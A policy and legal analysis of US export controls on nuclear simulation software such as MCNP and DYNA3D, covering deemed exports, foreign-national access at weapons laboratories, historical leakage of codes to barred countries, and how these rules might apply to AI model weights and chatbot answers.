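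The exceptions in the Commerce and Energy rules are nearly circular. A firm that wants to sell a reactor physics program to a country for which entry 0D999 requires no license could argue that Commerce has authorized the sale, so Part 810 does not apply. The Energy Department could answer that Commerce authorized nothing because it never considered the sale, and that Commerce never had authority to control the program. The department has the better argument, because the firm's reading would let exporters avoid Part 810 by finding any Commerce entry that required no license.

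A careful exporter would first check whether the software contains Restricted Data, since an ordinary export license cannot authorize the release of classified information. The exporter would then check whether the transfer would help with one of the Part 810 activities. If it would not, the exporter would check the Munitions List and then the Commerce list.

An exporter who is still unsure which rules apply can ask the agencies. The Department of Energy normally gives an advisory opinion on Part 810 within 30 days, and its General Counsel can give a legally binding one. The State Department decides whether an item is on the Munitions List, and Commerce will classify an item under its own list on request. Asking is safer, because willful violations of Part 810 can lead to prison.

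### Three programs under three departments

| Program | Department | License | After an authorized public release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCNP | Energy | General authorization for most work in approved countries; specific authorization elsewhere | Outside Part 810 |
| General-purpose hydrodynamics code | Commerce | None for most destinations and uses | Outside the EAR |
| Tool that models a detonation's environment | State | License or exemption for every destination | Published information is outside the ITAR; the program's status is less certain |

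Entry 0D999 lists software for radiation transport, which describes MCNP almost exactly. The RSICC agreement nevertheless places MCNP and its derivatives under Part 810, along with the reactor safety code RELAP, and gives no reason. An exporter could reasonably object that a general transport code with medical uses is not reactor technology.

The nuclear industry has complained about broad readings of this kind. Glasgow and colleagues gave the example of a reactor coolant pump, for which international guidelines covered information needed to develop, produce or use the pump, while the Energy Department controlled technical information merely related to it. The department revised Part 810 in 2015, and the current rule defines development, production and use. But the RSICC form dates from June 2016, so the revision did not remove MCNP from the rule's coverage.

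According to the RSICC form, the department's extra review of applicants from outside the approved list covers every RSICC code, not just MCNP, and is a policy additional to Part 810. It may therefore make little difference to a foreign applicant which regulation applies.

Part 810 does not apply to technology that the public can get without restriction, so anyone may send MCNP's online theory manual abroad. The rule would also stop applying to the program if Los Alamos put all of it online in the same way. A licensee who posted a copy without permission could hardly claim this exclusion, because the posting would be an unauthorized transfer.

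The exclusion for fundamental research covers the results of the research, not the tools used to produce them. A university team that models a new reactor with MCNP and will publish all its results can share those results with foreign colleagues, but it cannot share MCNP. The team loses the exclusion if a corporate sponsor is allowed to remove trade secrets before publication, according to the Department of Energy.

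Suppose a company sells a general-purpose hydrodynamics program that can simulate water flowing over a dam. The program is on the Commerce list because entry 0D999 covers software for hydrodynamic calculations, whether or not the use is nuclear. The company can sell it to most countries without a license, but needs one for Iraq or North Korea. The company should also stop a sale to a permitted country if it learns that the buyer works on nuclear explosives.

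If the company added a module for coolant inside a reactor and trained a foreign utility to use it, the module and the training would probably fall under Part 810, which covers equipment that controls or touches a reactor's primary coolant. Commerce would still regulate the original dam program.

If the company instead lets anyone download the dam program without restriction, the program is published and no longer subject to the EAR. Even the license requirements for Iraq and North Korea would no longer apply, although separate sanctions laws might still restrict dealings with those countries. Software from fundamental research is also outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it, so a university group that writes a similar program as open software would not normally need to contact Commerce.

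A satellite manufacturer might write a program that models the environment of a nuclear detonation in space to calculate how much radiation its electronics would receive. Under the wording proposed in 2013, the program would fall under Category XVI, and the manufacturer would need a State Department license or an exemption to export it to any country, including allies.

The program's physics could be much less sensitive than MCNP's. It might take the explosion's radiation from an unclassified table and calculate only how much gets through the satellite's walls. MCNP could do the same calculation with a suitable input file, but this would presumably not bring MCNP under the ITAR, since it is a general program that the Energy Department already controls. A package that combined a transport code with ready-made input files for nuclear explosions would be much more likely to fall under the ITAR.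 A code that simulated the inside of the weapon would normally be Restricted Data.

The ITAR also exclude information in the public domain, including the results that researchers at American universities ordinarily publish from fundamental research. The ITAR therefore don't cover a published equation for how radiation spreads from an explosion. The manufacturer may not be able to exempt its program by posting it online, because Category XVI lists the modeling tool itself as well as information about it. The manufacturer would be wise to get the State Department's approval first.

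### The control on closed model weights

Commerce added model weights to its export control list in January 2025, as part of a larger rule on AI chips usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Federal Register abstract describes a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The entry, 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations.

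The eCFR text gives the example of a simple network, which takes about 6ND operations to train, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training data. By this estimate, a model with a trillion weights would reach the limit of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion pieces of text. A model with 100 billion weights would need ten times as much text.

The count did not depend on what the model had learned. The weights of a small model trained on unpublished reports about reactor design would be far below the limit, while those of a giant model trained entirely on poetry would be above it. The classification rules for weapons codes take nearly the opposite approach, since one adjusted table can make a small program secret.

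Commerce also exempted published weights. A modified version of a published model stayed exempt unless the developer had added at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations of training. Closed models were also exempt if they had been trained with no more computing than it would take to match the best published model, so the control would have covered fewer closed models as published ones improved.

The entry also covered distillation. If more than 10% of a new model's training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that produced those data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it too. A model trained with 10^25 operations on the answers of a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 would therefore have been over the limit. This test is clearer than the undefined term "derivative" in the MCNP agreement,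 although a developer might not know how much computing went into someone else's model.

Exporting covered weights to any country required a license, but many companies could have used an exception. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights to any country not under a US arms embargo. Weights stored abroad also had to meet strict security conditions.

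The control never had any practical effect. Companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, one version of the announcement described the rescission as "announced" and another as "initiated". The difference mattered because Commerce had not yet gone through the procedure for removing a regulation. In May 2026 the rule was still legally in force, and three months later 4E091 was still on the Commerce list.

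Commerce removed the entry in an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). For the 18 months before that, a company that sent closed weights abroad without a license might have broken a rule that Commerce had promised not to enforce.

The new rule focuses on computing power. The announcement by BIS (2026), Commerce's export bureau, covers access to advanced chips and servers through foreign data centers and does not mention weights. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a license if they know a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Holland & Knight note that the requirement can apply when a data center's customer trains models for such a company or provides models to it. Training or providing a model can therefore create a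 license requirement for the chips involved, even if the model's weights need no license.

At the end of 2026, no entry on the Commerce list specifically covered model weights. Closed weights are presumably EAR99, the label for unlisted items, unless another entry covers them. Their developers would still have to observe embargoes and the restrictions on helping nuclear weapons programs. Published weights should be outside the EAR altogether, like the published dam program.

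### Could a model's answers be Part 810 assistance?

A foreign engineer can get help from a model without receiving its weights. Commerce traditionally did not regulate this kind of service under the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier Commerce advice that renting out computing capacity is not an export, because the provider sends the user no product, software or technology. The November rule makes an exception for some data centers. Part 810, however, has always covered help as well as files, so a developer might need authorization for its model's answers even if it never shares the weights.

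An engineer in a country outside the approved list might ask an American company's unclassified model how to improve a process for making reactor fuel. Fuel fabrication is a covered activity, and the rule applies even to people who take part in such activities indirectly. The international guidelines that Glasgow and colleagues describe define technical assistance to include instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting. A model that suggests changes, checks the engineer's calculations and answers follow-up questions does much of what a consultant does.

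The model's answers may fall under Part 810 even if the developer trained it only on public documents. The Department of Energy warns that an unpublished interpretation or analysis of public information may itself be covered. An answer worked out for one engineer's process is quite likely to be such an analysis, even if every fact in it is public.

A stronger argument for the developer is that it has not chosen to help anyone with nuclear work. The department says a company needs authorization to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national, but not merely to employ one. By the same reasoning, merely offering a general chatbot abroad should not require authorization. The rule would also not cover many of the chatbot's answers on nuclear subjects, because they repeat published information or concern excluded subjects such as uranium mining and ordinary spent fuel storage.

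To follow the reporting rules, an exporter must also know who is getting the help. For some transfers, the recipient's government must give assurances about how the technology will be used. A developer with millions of users could not do this for each answer its chatbot gives. The rule would be hard to follow, but that does not show that Congress or the department meant to exempt chatbots. The department's guidance is of little help, since its latest questions date from April 2019 and none concerns language models.

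Publishing the weights might strengthen the developer's position under Part 810. If anyone can download the model without restriction, the developer can argue that it has released publicly available technology and that the foreign engineer is assisting herself. A company that keeps its weights secret and runs the model on its own server to answer the same question is closer to a consultant. Part 810 could therefore burden a developer who keeps control of the model more than one who publishes it, even though hosting has safety advantages.

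Two cases seem fairly clear. A general model's explanation of how a reactor works, drawn from textbook material, is not controlled assistance. If a reactor manufacturer fine-tunes a model on unpublished design files and gives a foreign utility access to it, Part 810 should apply just as it would to the files, whether the utility receives the weights or only the answers. The case of the foreign engineer with the fuel problem falls somewhere between these two, and the argument for coverage gets stronger as the model's advice becomes more original and specific.

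A developer has most reason to be careful with enrichment and reprocessing, because assistance with them needs specific authorization for every country. The developer could program the model to refuse detailed questions on these subjects, or ask the department's General Counsel for a binding opinion. The opinion would have to rest on what the model could do at the time of the request, and a later version might give much more capable help.

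## Foreign nationals and controlled codes

If an engineer in Ohio lets a foreign colleague read the source code of a controlled program over her shoulder, US law can treat that as an export to his home country, even though the code never left the United States. He may one day go home with what he has learned, and customs officers could not detect it.

*Export Control Overview* (Scarlett, 2023), a set of training slides for Los Alamos staff, explains that under the deemed export rule, telling or showing controlled information to a foreign national is enough to count as an export. It gives access to source code by foreign nationals in the United States as an example of export-controlled information.

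### Who counts as foreign

Neither Part 810 nor the EAR treats a US permanent resident (a green card holder) as foreign. The Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) does not treat refugees, people granted asylum, or US citizens who hold a second citizenship as foreign either.

The regimes differ on people with more than one foreign citizenship. Under the EAR, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security counts only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The Energy Department considers every citizenship a person holds. The ITAR also include citizenships the person used to hold, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

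| Person | Part 810 | EAR | ITAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iranian who later also became French | France and Iran, case by case | France | France and Iran |
| Indian who became Canadian and renounced Indian citizenship | Normally Canada | Canada | Canada and India |
| Iranian with a US green card | Not foreign | Not foreign | Not foreign |

Under the EAR, the order in which a person acquired citizenships matters. A French citizen who later became Iranian would count as Iranian, although she holds the same two passports as the person in the first row. Employers can apply this rule quickly, but it can leave out a tie that is still strong. In unclear cases, officials look at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.

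The regimes also differ on executables. The EAR rule on deemed exports covers source code "but not object code", so a company could give a foreign employee in the United States the executable of the dam program from the previous section without making a deemed export. The Department of Energy's guidance on Part 810 contains no such exception and gives "the use of computer codes" as an example of what the rule covers. A foreign national who runs MCNP may therefore be receiving controlled assistance even if she never sees its source code.

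None of these rules can give anyone access to a classified code. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1988), an audit of foreign visits to the weapons laboratories, the Atomic Energy Act prohibits sharing weapons information with foreign countries unless the President authorizes it. The foreigners who had access for classified purposes at the time were mainly British. Scarlett's slides still list joint working groups with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and Ministry of Defence. Foreign nationals therefore cannot get access to classified codes, however clean their personal records, unless their government has an agreement with the United States.

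### A postdoc, a class and the source code

Suppose a French postdoctoral researcher is at a US university on a temporary visa and wants to take the online MCNP class that Los Alamos has scheduled for June 2027. She then wants to run the code for her research and eventually read its source.

RSICC checks her first, because *MCNP6 for Nuclear Safeguards Practitioners*, Los Alamos National Laboratory's page for the class, requires proof of an MCNP license. She needs only the executable for the class. France is on the Energy Department's approved list, so she goes through RSICC's ordinary screening.

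Foreign nationals go through a separate check to attend the MCNP class, even though every student already has the code. Scarlett uses this training as an example of how Part 810 applies at Los Alamos. Applicants must send identification, list all their citizenships, and account for their work and education since age 18, without gaps. Those born in a country outside the approved list must also show that they are not citizens of it. The laboratory's Foreign Visits Office normally needs at least 60 days, and the deadline for non-citizens is March 19, 80 days before the class begins.

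Once she has her license, she can run the executable on its usual terms without another review.

A French citizen who wants to read the source code needs RSICC to approve the package that includes it, which LANL warns may take longer. She cannot use a labmate's copy instead, because his license does not allow him to pass the code on. That restriction applies even though Part 810 may already authorize the transfer to her, subject to a report. If she worked at Los Alamos, its Export Control Team would have to approve her access first.

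An Indian colleague would have more trouble at every step because India is not on the approved list. Los Alamos could not process his registration for the class and would send it to the Energy Department. If RSICC approved him only for its cloud server, he presumably could not take the class, since students must install MCNP on their own computers.

His employer would normally need a specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy before he could receive controlled technology directly. The application must list his citizenships, every country where he has lived for more than six months, his education, all his jobs and his visa status. He must also sign a promise never to use the technology for nuclear explosives or any military purpose. A national laboratory does the technical review, the State Department must agree, and three other agencies give their views.

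Under the 2016 guidance, the department no longer asks the employee's home government for nonproliferation assurances for deemed exports. Roma, Stenger and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Department Revises its Part 810 Guidance on Nuclear Export Controls*, write that this requirement had delayed authorizations. Asking a foreign government to vouch for what one of its citizens would do in an American office also made little sense.

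If either researcher gets a green card, the export rules no longer restrict what colleagues in the United States may show them. But the Energy Department's order on visits treats everyone who is not a US citizen as foreign, so Los Alamos still tracks permanent residents, and they must send the same documents for the class. If the postdoc later takes her copy home to France, that is an ordinary export, even if she has a green card.

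### What GAO found in 1988

Background checks protect a code only if they are complete before the person gets access. GAO examined visits made to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia between January 1986 and September 1987, when about 6,700 foreign nationals came for unclassified work. The background checks for these visits were searches of FBI and CIA files.

| | Communist countries | Other sensitive countries |
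| --- | --- | --- |
| Visitors in the sample | 181 | 637 |
| Required a background check | 176 | 77 |
| Check completed before the visit | 6 | 14 |
| Completed during or after the visit | 51 | 17 |
| Never obtained | 119 | 46 |

The department completed about 3% of the required checks on visitors from communist countries in time. It admitted three suspected foreign agents. Sixty-five of the visitors came from foreign organizations that the department had listed as suspected of nuclear weapons work, but the field offices that approved visits did not know the list existed.

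Officials replied that the checks were only a supplement. They assumed every visitor was a risk and relied mainly on escorts, security plans and reports written after the visit. But the laboratories had produced only 89 of the 248 required security plans and about a quarter of the reports.

The reviewers also did not reliably notice sensitive subjects. In the sample of 818 visits, the department had identified one as involving a sensitive subject. GAO found at least 37 more, on topics such as inertial confinement fusion and uranium enrichment. Staff at Los Alamos generally treated anything unclassified as open for discussion. They reasonably complained that nearly everything they did had uses in both weapons and basic science, and that headquarters had not explained where to draw the line.

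Denying a visitor access to a site does not necessarily stop him from working with its staff elsewhere. The department refused to admit one visitor, so he met laboratory staff off site. He then got into another federal facility, where his laboratory host helped him watch his own program run on a supercomputer.

Stricter rules alone did not help. In August 1986 the office overseeing Livermore decided that it must have background check results before admitting anyone from a communist country. Of the next 30 such visitors, two had completed checks, 15 received waivers, and 13 got in with neither. The intelligence agencies sometimes took more than six months to answer, and the laboratories did not want to wait.

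GAO did not establish how much the visitors learned. The FBI would not discuss its investigations, and the CIA would not show GAO its files. The audit therefore provides strong evidence that the controls failed but little evidence of how much damage resulted. A 1983 department study had concluded that the country might have lost a significant amount of important technology through such visits.

### The present rules and their cost

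Congress has since written GAO's main recommendation into law. The three weapons laboratories may not admit a citizen of a sensitive country beyond their public areas until the government completes a background review, according to the statute's text on CustomsMobile. Congress also urged the agencies to finish each review within 15 days.

Since April 15, 2025, citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have been banned from the same areas. The ban exempts US permanent residents (Ambrose, 2024). The Secretary of Energy can waive it for an individual by certifying to Congress, 30 days ahead, that the visit serves national security and will reveal no classified or restricted data (U.S. Code, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*). The Biden administration had objected to an earlier version because the laboratories already screened visitors (ExchangeMonitor,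 *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors*, 2024).

Some senators want to extend the ban on Chinese citizens to all 17 national laboratories. In a letter published in EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, two of them cite Energy Department figures for fiscal 2025 of about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 people in formal employment. The senators present these numbers as a measure of exposure, but the numbers could also indicate how much staff and collaboration the laboratories would lose. The senators also ask how many of these people can use export-controlled technology, which is the figure needed to judge the security gain.

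The senators' best argument is that China can pressure its citizens. According to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, they believe vetting cannot be enough because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services and the government intimidates people abroad. A background check cannot show what an official might later force someone to do. But citizenship is at best a rough guide to who is vulnerable. The existing ban exempts permanent residents, even though a green card does not protect a researcher's parents in China.

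The known cases give only modest support to nationality rules. Wen Ho Lee was a naturalized US citizen, so a rule about foreign nationals would not have stopped him. Scarlett describes two export violations at Los Alamos: a shipment of equipment to barred Russian organizations in 2000 and the publication of restricted equation-of-state data in 2017. Neither involved disclosure to a foreign colleague, though that would be much harder to detect because a conversation leaves no shipping record.

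### Foreign staff at AI developers

Foreign researchers at an AI developer could use a model, read its training code or have a copy of its weights, and each form of access gives them something different.

A researcher who only sends prompts often gets little more than a customer would, unless the prompts go to an internal model that has fewer safeguards or was trained on unpublished technical data, such as reactor design files. Giving a foreign employee in California an answer that drew on those files could be a deemed export under Part 810.

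The training code is source code, so the deemed export rule fits it best. But the code mostly reveals how the developer trains models, and contains little of what the model has learned about weapons. Ordinary training code is also probably not on a control list, and if it isn't, most foreign employees could read it without a license.

The rule is least suited to weights, because nobody can read them but anyone with the file can run and retrain them. If officials treated weights as object code, a foreign employee could receive the developer's most sensitive file in the office without a deemed export, yet might need a license to read a controlled training script. Commerce's short-lived entry for closed weights avoided this problem by listing them as technology instead of software.

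Consider a hypothetical developer with 1,000 researchers, 400 of them foreign nationals, and 25 people who can copy the weights. Reviewing every foreigner who reads the training code could involve all 400. Reviewing only the foreigners who can copy the weights would involve about ten people, if foreigners make up the same share of that group. The developer could carefully review ten people before giving them access, but trying to review 400 would probably lead to the waivers and late checks that GAO found.

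*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel 2026) argues that American AI companies can protect national security and still recruit the best researchers from abroad if they vet staff according to risk. Part 810 already takes a similar approach at nuclear power plants. A foreign employee from a country not on the approved list may receive controlled reactor technology without a specific authorization if he works lawfully for a US employer, has signed a confidentiality agreement, and has met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirements for unescorted access to the plant. The employer must also notify the Energy Department of his access to the technology.

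AI developers have no comparable public standard for access to weights. If the government created one, it should apply to Americans too, since they can also copy the weights. Citizenship could still count as one risk factor for the 25 people with access, because a developer can usually give other work to a researcher who is denied it. Barring the other 390 foreign researchers from the company would do the company far more harm and add little protection, since they cannot copy the weights.

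## How controlled codes reached countries barred from them

A country that cannot get a US license today may still have a controlled code. It may have received a copy lawfully before the rules tightened, obtained one through a third country, or used an unlicensed copy. The evidence is strongest for lawful releases, because the sellers kept some records, and weakest for unlicensed copying.

### Codes the laboratories gave out themselves

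In June 1989 GAO published an audit of unclassified information from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia that might help a foreign weapons program. The audit focused on countries the Energy Department called sensitive, which were communist states, countries suspected of developing nuclear weapons, and others the department considered a security risk. These countries could obtain most unclassified codes.

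The department sold its codes through the National Energy Software Center in Argonne, Illinois. In May 1988 the center had more than 1,400 codes, and sensitive countries could buy about 870 of them. The department made these countries wait until a code was two years old, but only to give American companies a head start. The center also sent each request from these countries to Defense Programs, the department's weapons office. By June 1988 that office had denied or was still reviewing 27 requests for 43 codes, including requests from Iraq, Iran and Pakistan.

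Pakistan obtained DYNA2D and DYNA3D, two Livermore programs that calculate how components respond to stress. GAO examined these and three other codes because intelligence agency officials had said that communist or other sensitive countries had acquired all five for their relevance to US weapons research. Defense Programs officials said they began reviewing requests like Pakistan's in late 1984 or early 1985, and that Pakistan had received nothing from the center since. GAO's sales records start in October 1984, so if the officials were right, Pakistan bought both codes within the few months before the review began.

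The sales records do not account for the other three codes. The foreign buyers were in Belgium, France, Japan and Pakistan, and only Pakistan was a sensitive country. If the intelligence officials were right, sensitive countries must have got the other codes before October 1984 or from someone other than the center.

These countries may have just asked the laboratories for the codes. Department and laboratory officials told GAO that foreigners frequently requested codes directly from the staff, and the laboratories did not have to record these requests. For 1986 and 1987, Los Alamos had a record of only five direct requests from communist countries, and it sent a computer code to Poland in response to one of them. After the laboratory began logging direct requests in August 1988, it received about 400 a month. Many of these were presumably for reports, and they may not all have come from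 sensitive countries, but the earlier count was clearly far from complete.

Whether a request got a careful review could depend on which employee received it. A Pakistani who had worked at Los Alamos wrote from home for a formerly classified report about plutonium metal. Headquarters learned of the request only because a curious employee asked about it, and recommended withholding the report. According to department documents, the laboratory would otherwise have sent it.

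GAO found little sign that countries were secretly evading the controls, and they had little need to. In 1987 the Commerce Department received more than 1,100 requests to export certain equipment with both civilian and weapons uses to 12 sensitive countries, and approved all but 23.

GAO could not determine whether any country had used the information to develop nuclear weapons. A Sandia official thought six popular reports could help after reading only their abstracts, but changed his mind when he read the reports themselves. A Los Alamos official also thought the reports were of little use, but added that the laboratories had released far more useful material for valid reasons.

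### Sending every code through one center

GAO recommended that the laboratories send all their codes to the software center and refer all requests there. The department's order already required them to submit unclassified codes, but Sandia, which wrote about a hundred codes a year, submitted fewer than 20 in fiscal 1987. Defense Programs officials explained that the laboratories sent in only finished codes with complete documentation. A foreign scientist could still ask the author for an unfinished code without the center's knowledge.

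A single center would also make patterns easier to see. If a country asked one laboratory for a transport code and another for a hydrodynamics code, each request might look ordinary to its recipient, but someone who saw both would have reason to ask what the country was working on.

GAO later marked all four of its recommendations as implemented, but the department's changes seem incomplete. The department had told the laboratories to send their unclassified weapons-related codes to the center, under the same order they had been neglecting. Its new system for foreign requests would not log all of them. The department was still considering whether to ask Congress for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. Without one, it could have to give unclassified information to anyone who filed a request, even if it had decided that the information should stay in the country.

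As with Oak Ridge's SCALE code, new restrictions could not control copies people already had. In one case GAO describes, the department restricted a Los Alamos report on recovering plutonium after copies had gone to about 190 locations, some abroad. The government also ordered MCNP's user manual off all public websites from November 26, 2001, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory later split the manual into three volumes and now publishes the theory online again.

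### Copies passed on by other countries

Buyers promised the software center that they would not redistribute a code without permission. Center officials told GAO that the department had no way to enforce this promise or to find out when someone had broken it.

In GAO's clearest example, a seller in Japan began marketing DYNA3D with pictures and results taken from Livermore's literature. The seller's brochure named the Livermore official to contact for more information. GAO does not report that any barred country bought the program this way.

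In a second case, a Livermore document stated that ENEA, a program library in Italy, routinely distributed codes to other countries, but Defense Programs officials replied that ENEA did not receive nuclear-related codes. Both statements could be true, depending on what the officials counted as nuclear-related. Livermore had developed the DYNA codes for the weapons program, but car manufacturers also used them, so an official could easily have considered them ordinary engineering software.

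The department also exchanged nuclear software directly with other governments, honoring about 75 requests in two years. These governments made the same promise, and the department could check it no better. The evidence shows that codes could travel through third countries, but not that a particular barred country received one.

### Papers from Iran and China that name MCNP

Published papers are the main public evidence that people use MCNP in countries where they normally cannot get a license. Two such papers appeared in the Winter 2024 issue of the Iranian journal Radiation Physics and Engineering. *Benchmark MCNP computer code simulation results against experimental data of neutron flux* tests MCNPX 2.7.0 by comparing its simulation with measurements of the neutrons reaching a sample in the Tehran Research Reactor's imaging system. The other paper uses MCNPX to study the production of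 cobalt-60, a radiation source used in medicine and industry, in the reactor's core.

MCNPX 2.7.0 dates from 2011, so the copy cannot be left over from the years of looser controls that GAO examined. RSICC may distribute MCNP only to approved countries (Valentine, 2023), so an institute in Iran is very unlikely to have an ordinary license.

Still, a paper does not show how its authors got access to the code. One of them may have worked at a licensed institution abroad, or a licensed colleague in another country may have run the calculations. The paper also doesn't show how many copies of the code a country has.

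Some mentions do not show that the authors used the code. The Federation of American Scientists lists a paper given at a conference in Shiraz, Iran, in May 2000, whose title calls it an "overview" of RELAP5, the reactor safety code. Someone could write an overview from published reports without running the program.

The purpose of a calculation can be hard to judge. *Monte Carlo simulation of prompt gamma-ray spectra from depleted uranium* (2015), a Chinese-funded paper, used MCNP5 to calculate the gamma rays that uranium emits when fusion neutrons strike it. The authors evidently knew the code well, because they split the calculation into two steps to avoid a known weakness in how it handles such problems. They mention both diagnosing nuclear explosions and designing hybrid reactors as reasons to study this radiation. The same calculation is useful for both, so even a full description of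 it would not show why they wanted it.

There is more evidence that Iran modeled weapons than there is about which software it used. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that, according to two member states, Iran had modeled the explosive yield associated with weapon components. The agency had seen the results, according to the passage quoted by Common Dreams (2012), but the passage does not name a code or a supplier.

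*Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright, 2024) argues that Iran has continued weapons work by calling it civilian or non-nuclear military research, and that some of this work appears in Iran's open scientific literature, though its relevance to weapons varies. Albright told VOA (2024) that such modeling might partly explain a change in the US intelligence assessment of Iran. A US intelligence spokesperson said at the time that Iran's leader had not decided to resume the weapons program it suspended in 2003.

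If Gorwitz and colleagues are right, a paper's harmless title offers little reassurance that the research is unrelated to weapons, but it isn't evidence of weapons work either. No publicly documented case appears to link an unlicensed copy of MCNP to a weapons program. A secret program could still be using one, since its staff would have good reason not to publish.

### Journals and proof of license

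Journals could ask authors for proof that they are allowed to use MCNP, but they do not normally seem to do so. Annals of Nuclear Energy's *Guidelines for Publication of Manuscripts that Deal with Computer Codes and Simulations* give MCNP and RELAP5 as good examples of widely applied codes. They require authors to describe their simulations, including every adjustable constant, in enough detail for informed readers to reproduce them, but do not mention licenses.

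An editor could easily check for a license by asking for a forwarded e-mail from RSICC. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Proof of MCNP license*, people taking the agency's courses can log in to RSICC's website, have it e-mail them a list of the codes they are licensed to use, and forward the message.

Journals sometimes retract papers over unlicensed software. The *Ain Shams Engineering Journal* retracted two papers on dam failures after the maker of FLOW-3D, a commercial program for simulating fluids, complained that the authors had no license. The authors admitted this, according to Slashdot's *Academic Papers Yanked After Authors Found To Have Used Unlicensed Software*. There appears to be no public record of a similar retraction over MCNP. The known investigations that drew on RSICC's licensing records concerned its own customers, so they reveal little about people who never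 applied for a license.

A company that sells software has a reason to look for unlicensed users and complain. The US government has a security interest in MCNP, but it might prefer to let unlicensed users publish so that it can read their papers. If journals demanded proof of a license, some authors would probably publish elsewhere or leave out the code's name. They could keep using the code, and outsiders would lose one of the few signs of where it is in use.

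### Open and foreign substitutes

A barred user may not need MCNP. OpenMC, an open-source code that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulates neutrons in reactors by the same general method. Geant4, the open toolkit that some foreign students in the United States used in place of MCNP, is more common in particle physics and medicine. *A comparative Monte Carlo simulation study on shielding features* applied both Geant4 and MCNPX to a 3 mm thick glass disk between an X-ray source and a detector. A researcher without access to MCNP probably loses little when simulating an object this simple.

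Other countries have their own transport codes, such as FLUKA in Europe and PHITS in Japan. Los Alamos's *MCNP6 Simulation of Reactions of Interest to FRIB, Medical, and Space Applications* (2014) cites a study that compared FLUKA and PHITS with MCNPX and with MARS15, an American code. It also cites a report on two programs that simulate high-energy nuclear collisions for both MCNP6 and MARS15, so some of MCNP's physics is not unique to it.

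Alternative codes can be restricted too. RSICC may supply KRAKEN, another program in its collection, only to citizens of approved countries who are also located in one of them. It also limits the program to research and education.

If the main drawback of an open program is speed, a user can make up for it with more computing. Suppose, for illustration, that an open code takes five times as long as MCNP to follow each photon through the 10 cm slab. In the time MCNP needs for a million photons, the open code follows 200,000. About 1,350 of them get through, with a standard error of about 37, or 2.7%. MCNP's error would be about 1.2%. The user can match that by running the open code five times as long or on five computers.

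Trust in the answers is harder to replace, but published work gives people without MCNP part of the benefit of its validation. *Introduction to the Monte Carlo dose engine COMPASS for BNCT*, for example, compares a separate program for planning neutron cancer therapy with MCNP6. Both programs followed 200 million neutrons through a model of a patient's head and neck made of about 2.5 million small blocks. A developer elsewhere could test a new program against published results like these. The Tehran researchers could go further and check an open code against their reactor measurements, as they did with MCNPX.

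### Copied model weights

A developer cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them. It can close accounts and stop releasing new versions, but the copied file will keep working on any suitable computer. The developer may also never learn who is using it. Researchers who run MCNP usually name the version in their papers, but a person who gets technical advice from a stolen model doesn't have the same reason to mention it.

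A developer would repeat the laboratories' mistake if it let each team send weights to outside partners. It should instead route every transfer through one office, which could at least record who has a copy and notice when the same organization asks several teams for different models.

How much a copy is worth to a thief depends on what is freely available. If a closed model is a year ahead of the best open models and keeps that lead in every subject, a thief who copies it on the day of release gains about a year, and one who copies it nine months later gains about three months. After a year, an open model would do just as well, so guarding the old file would achieve little.

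This reasoning fails for a model trained on secret weapons data. Open models might surpass it at everything else and still lack what it learned from the secret data, because their developers never had that data. A small, outdated model from a weapons laboratory could therefore need protection for much longer than the most capable commercial model of its time.

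## From DYNA3D to LS-DYNA

DYNA3D, one of the two Livermore programs that Pakistan obtained in the 1980s, is the ancestor of LS-DYNA, a commercial program that car makers use to simulate crashes. Livermore wrote DYNA3D for work on a nuclear bomb, gave it away without restrictions, and later closed its own version to almost everyone outside the government.

### A bomb that had to survive its landing

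In the mid-1970s Livermore was developing a nuclear bomb called FUFO that a bomber could release at low altitude. *The History of LS-DYNA®* (Benson, 2007) gives its impact speed as about 40 meters a second (144 kilometers an hour), a speed that also occurs in bad highway accidents.

The engineers needed to know how the bomb's structure would respond to hitting the ground. Two-dimensional programs were inadequate, and a three-dimensional one then under development accepted only regular grids, which were of little use to engineers. John Hallquist, a mechanical engineer at the laboratory, wrote a 5,000-line program for the problem, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Labs Looks at DYNA3D* (2024). The FUFO project was cancelled, but Hallquist kept developing the program.

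DYNA3D divides an object into small pieces called elements and advances the simulation in small time steps. At each step it calculates how much each element has deformed, uses a model of the material to find the resulting forces, and moves the elements' corners in response to those forces. It also checks whether any surfaces have touched. Each step must be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 meters a second and crosses a 5 mm element in a microsecond, so simulating a crash that lasts a tenth of a second takes at least 100,000 steps.

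A much simpler calculation shows why the same program suits bombs and cars. Suppose a car of mass m hits a wall at speed v, and its front end resists like a spring of stiffness k. If all the energy of motion goes into the spring, then ½mv² = ½kx², and the front end is crushed by

x = v√(m/k)

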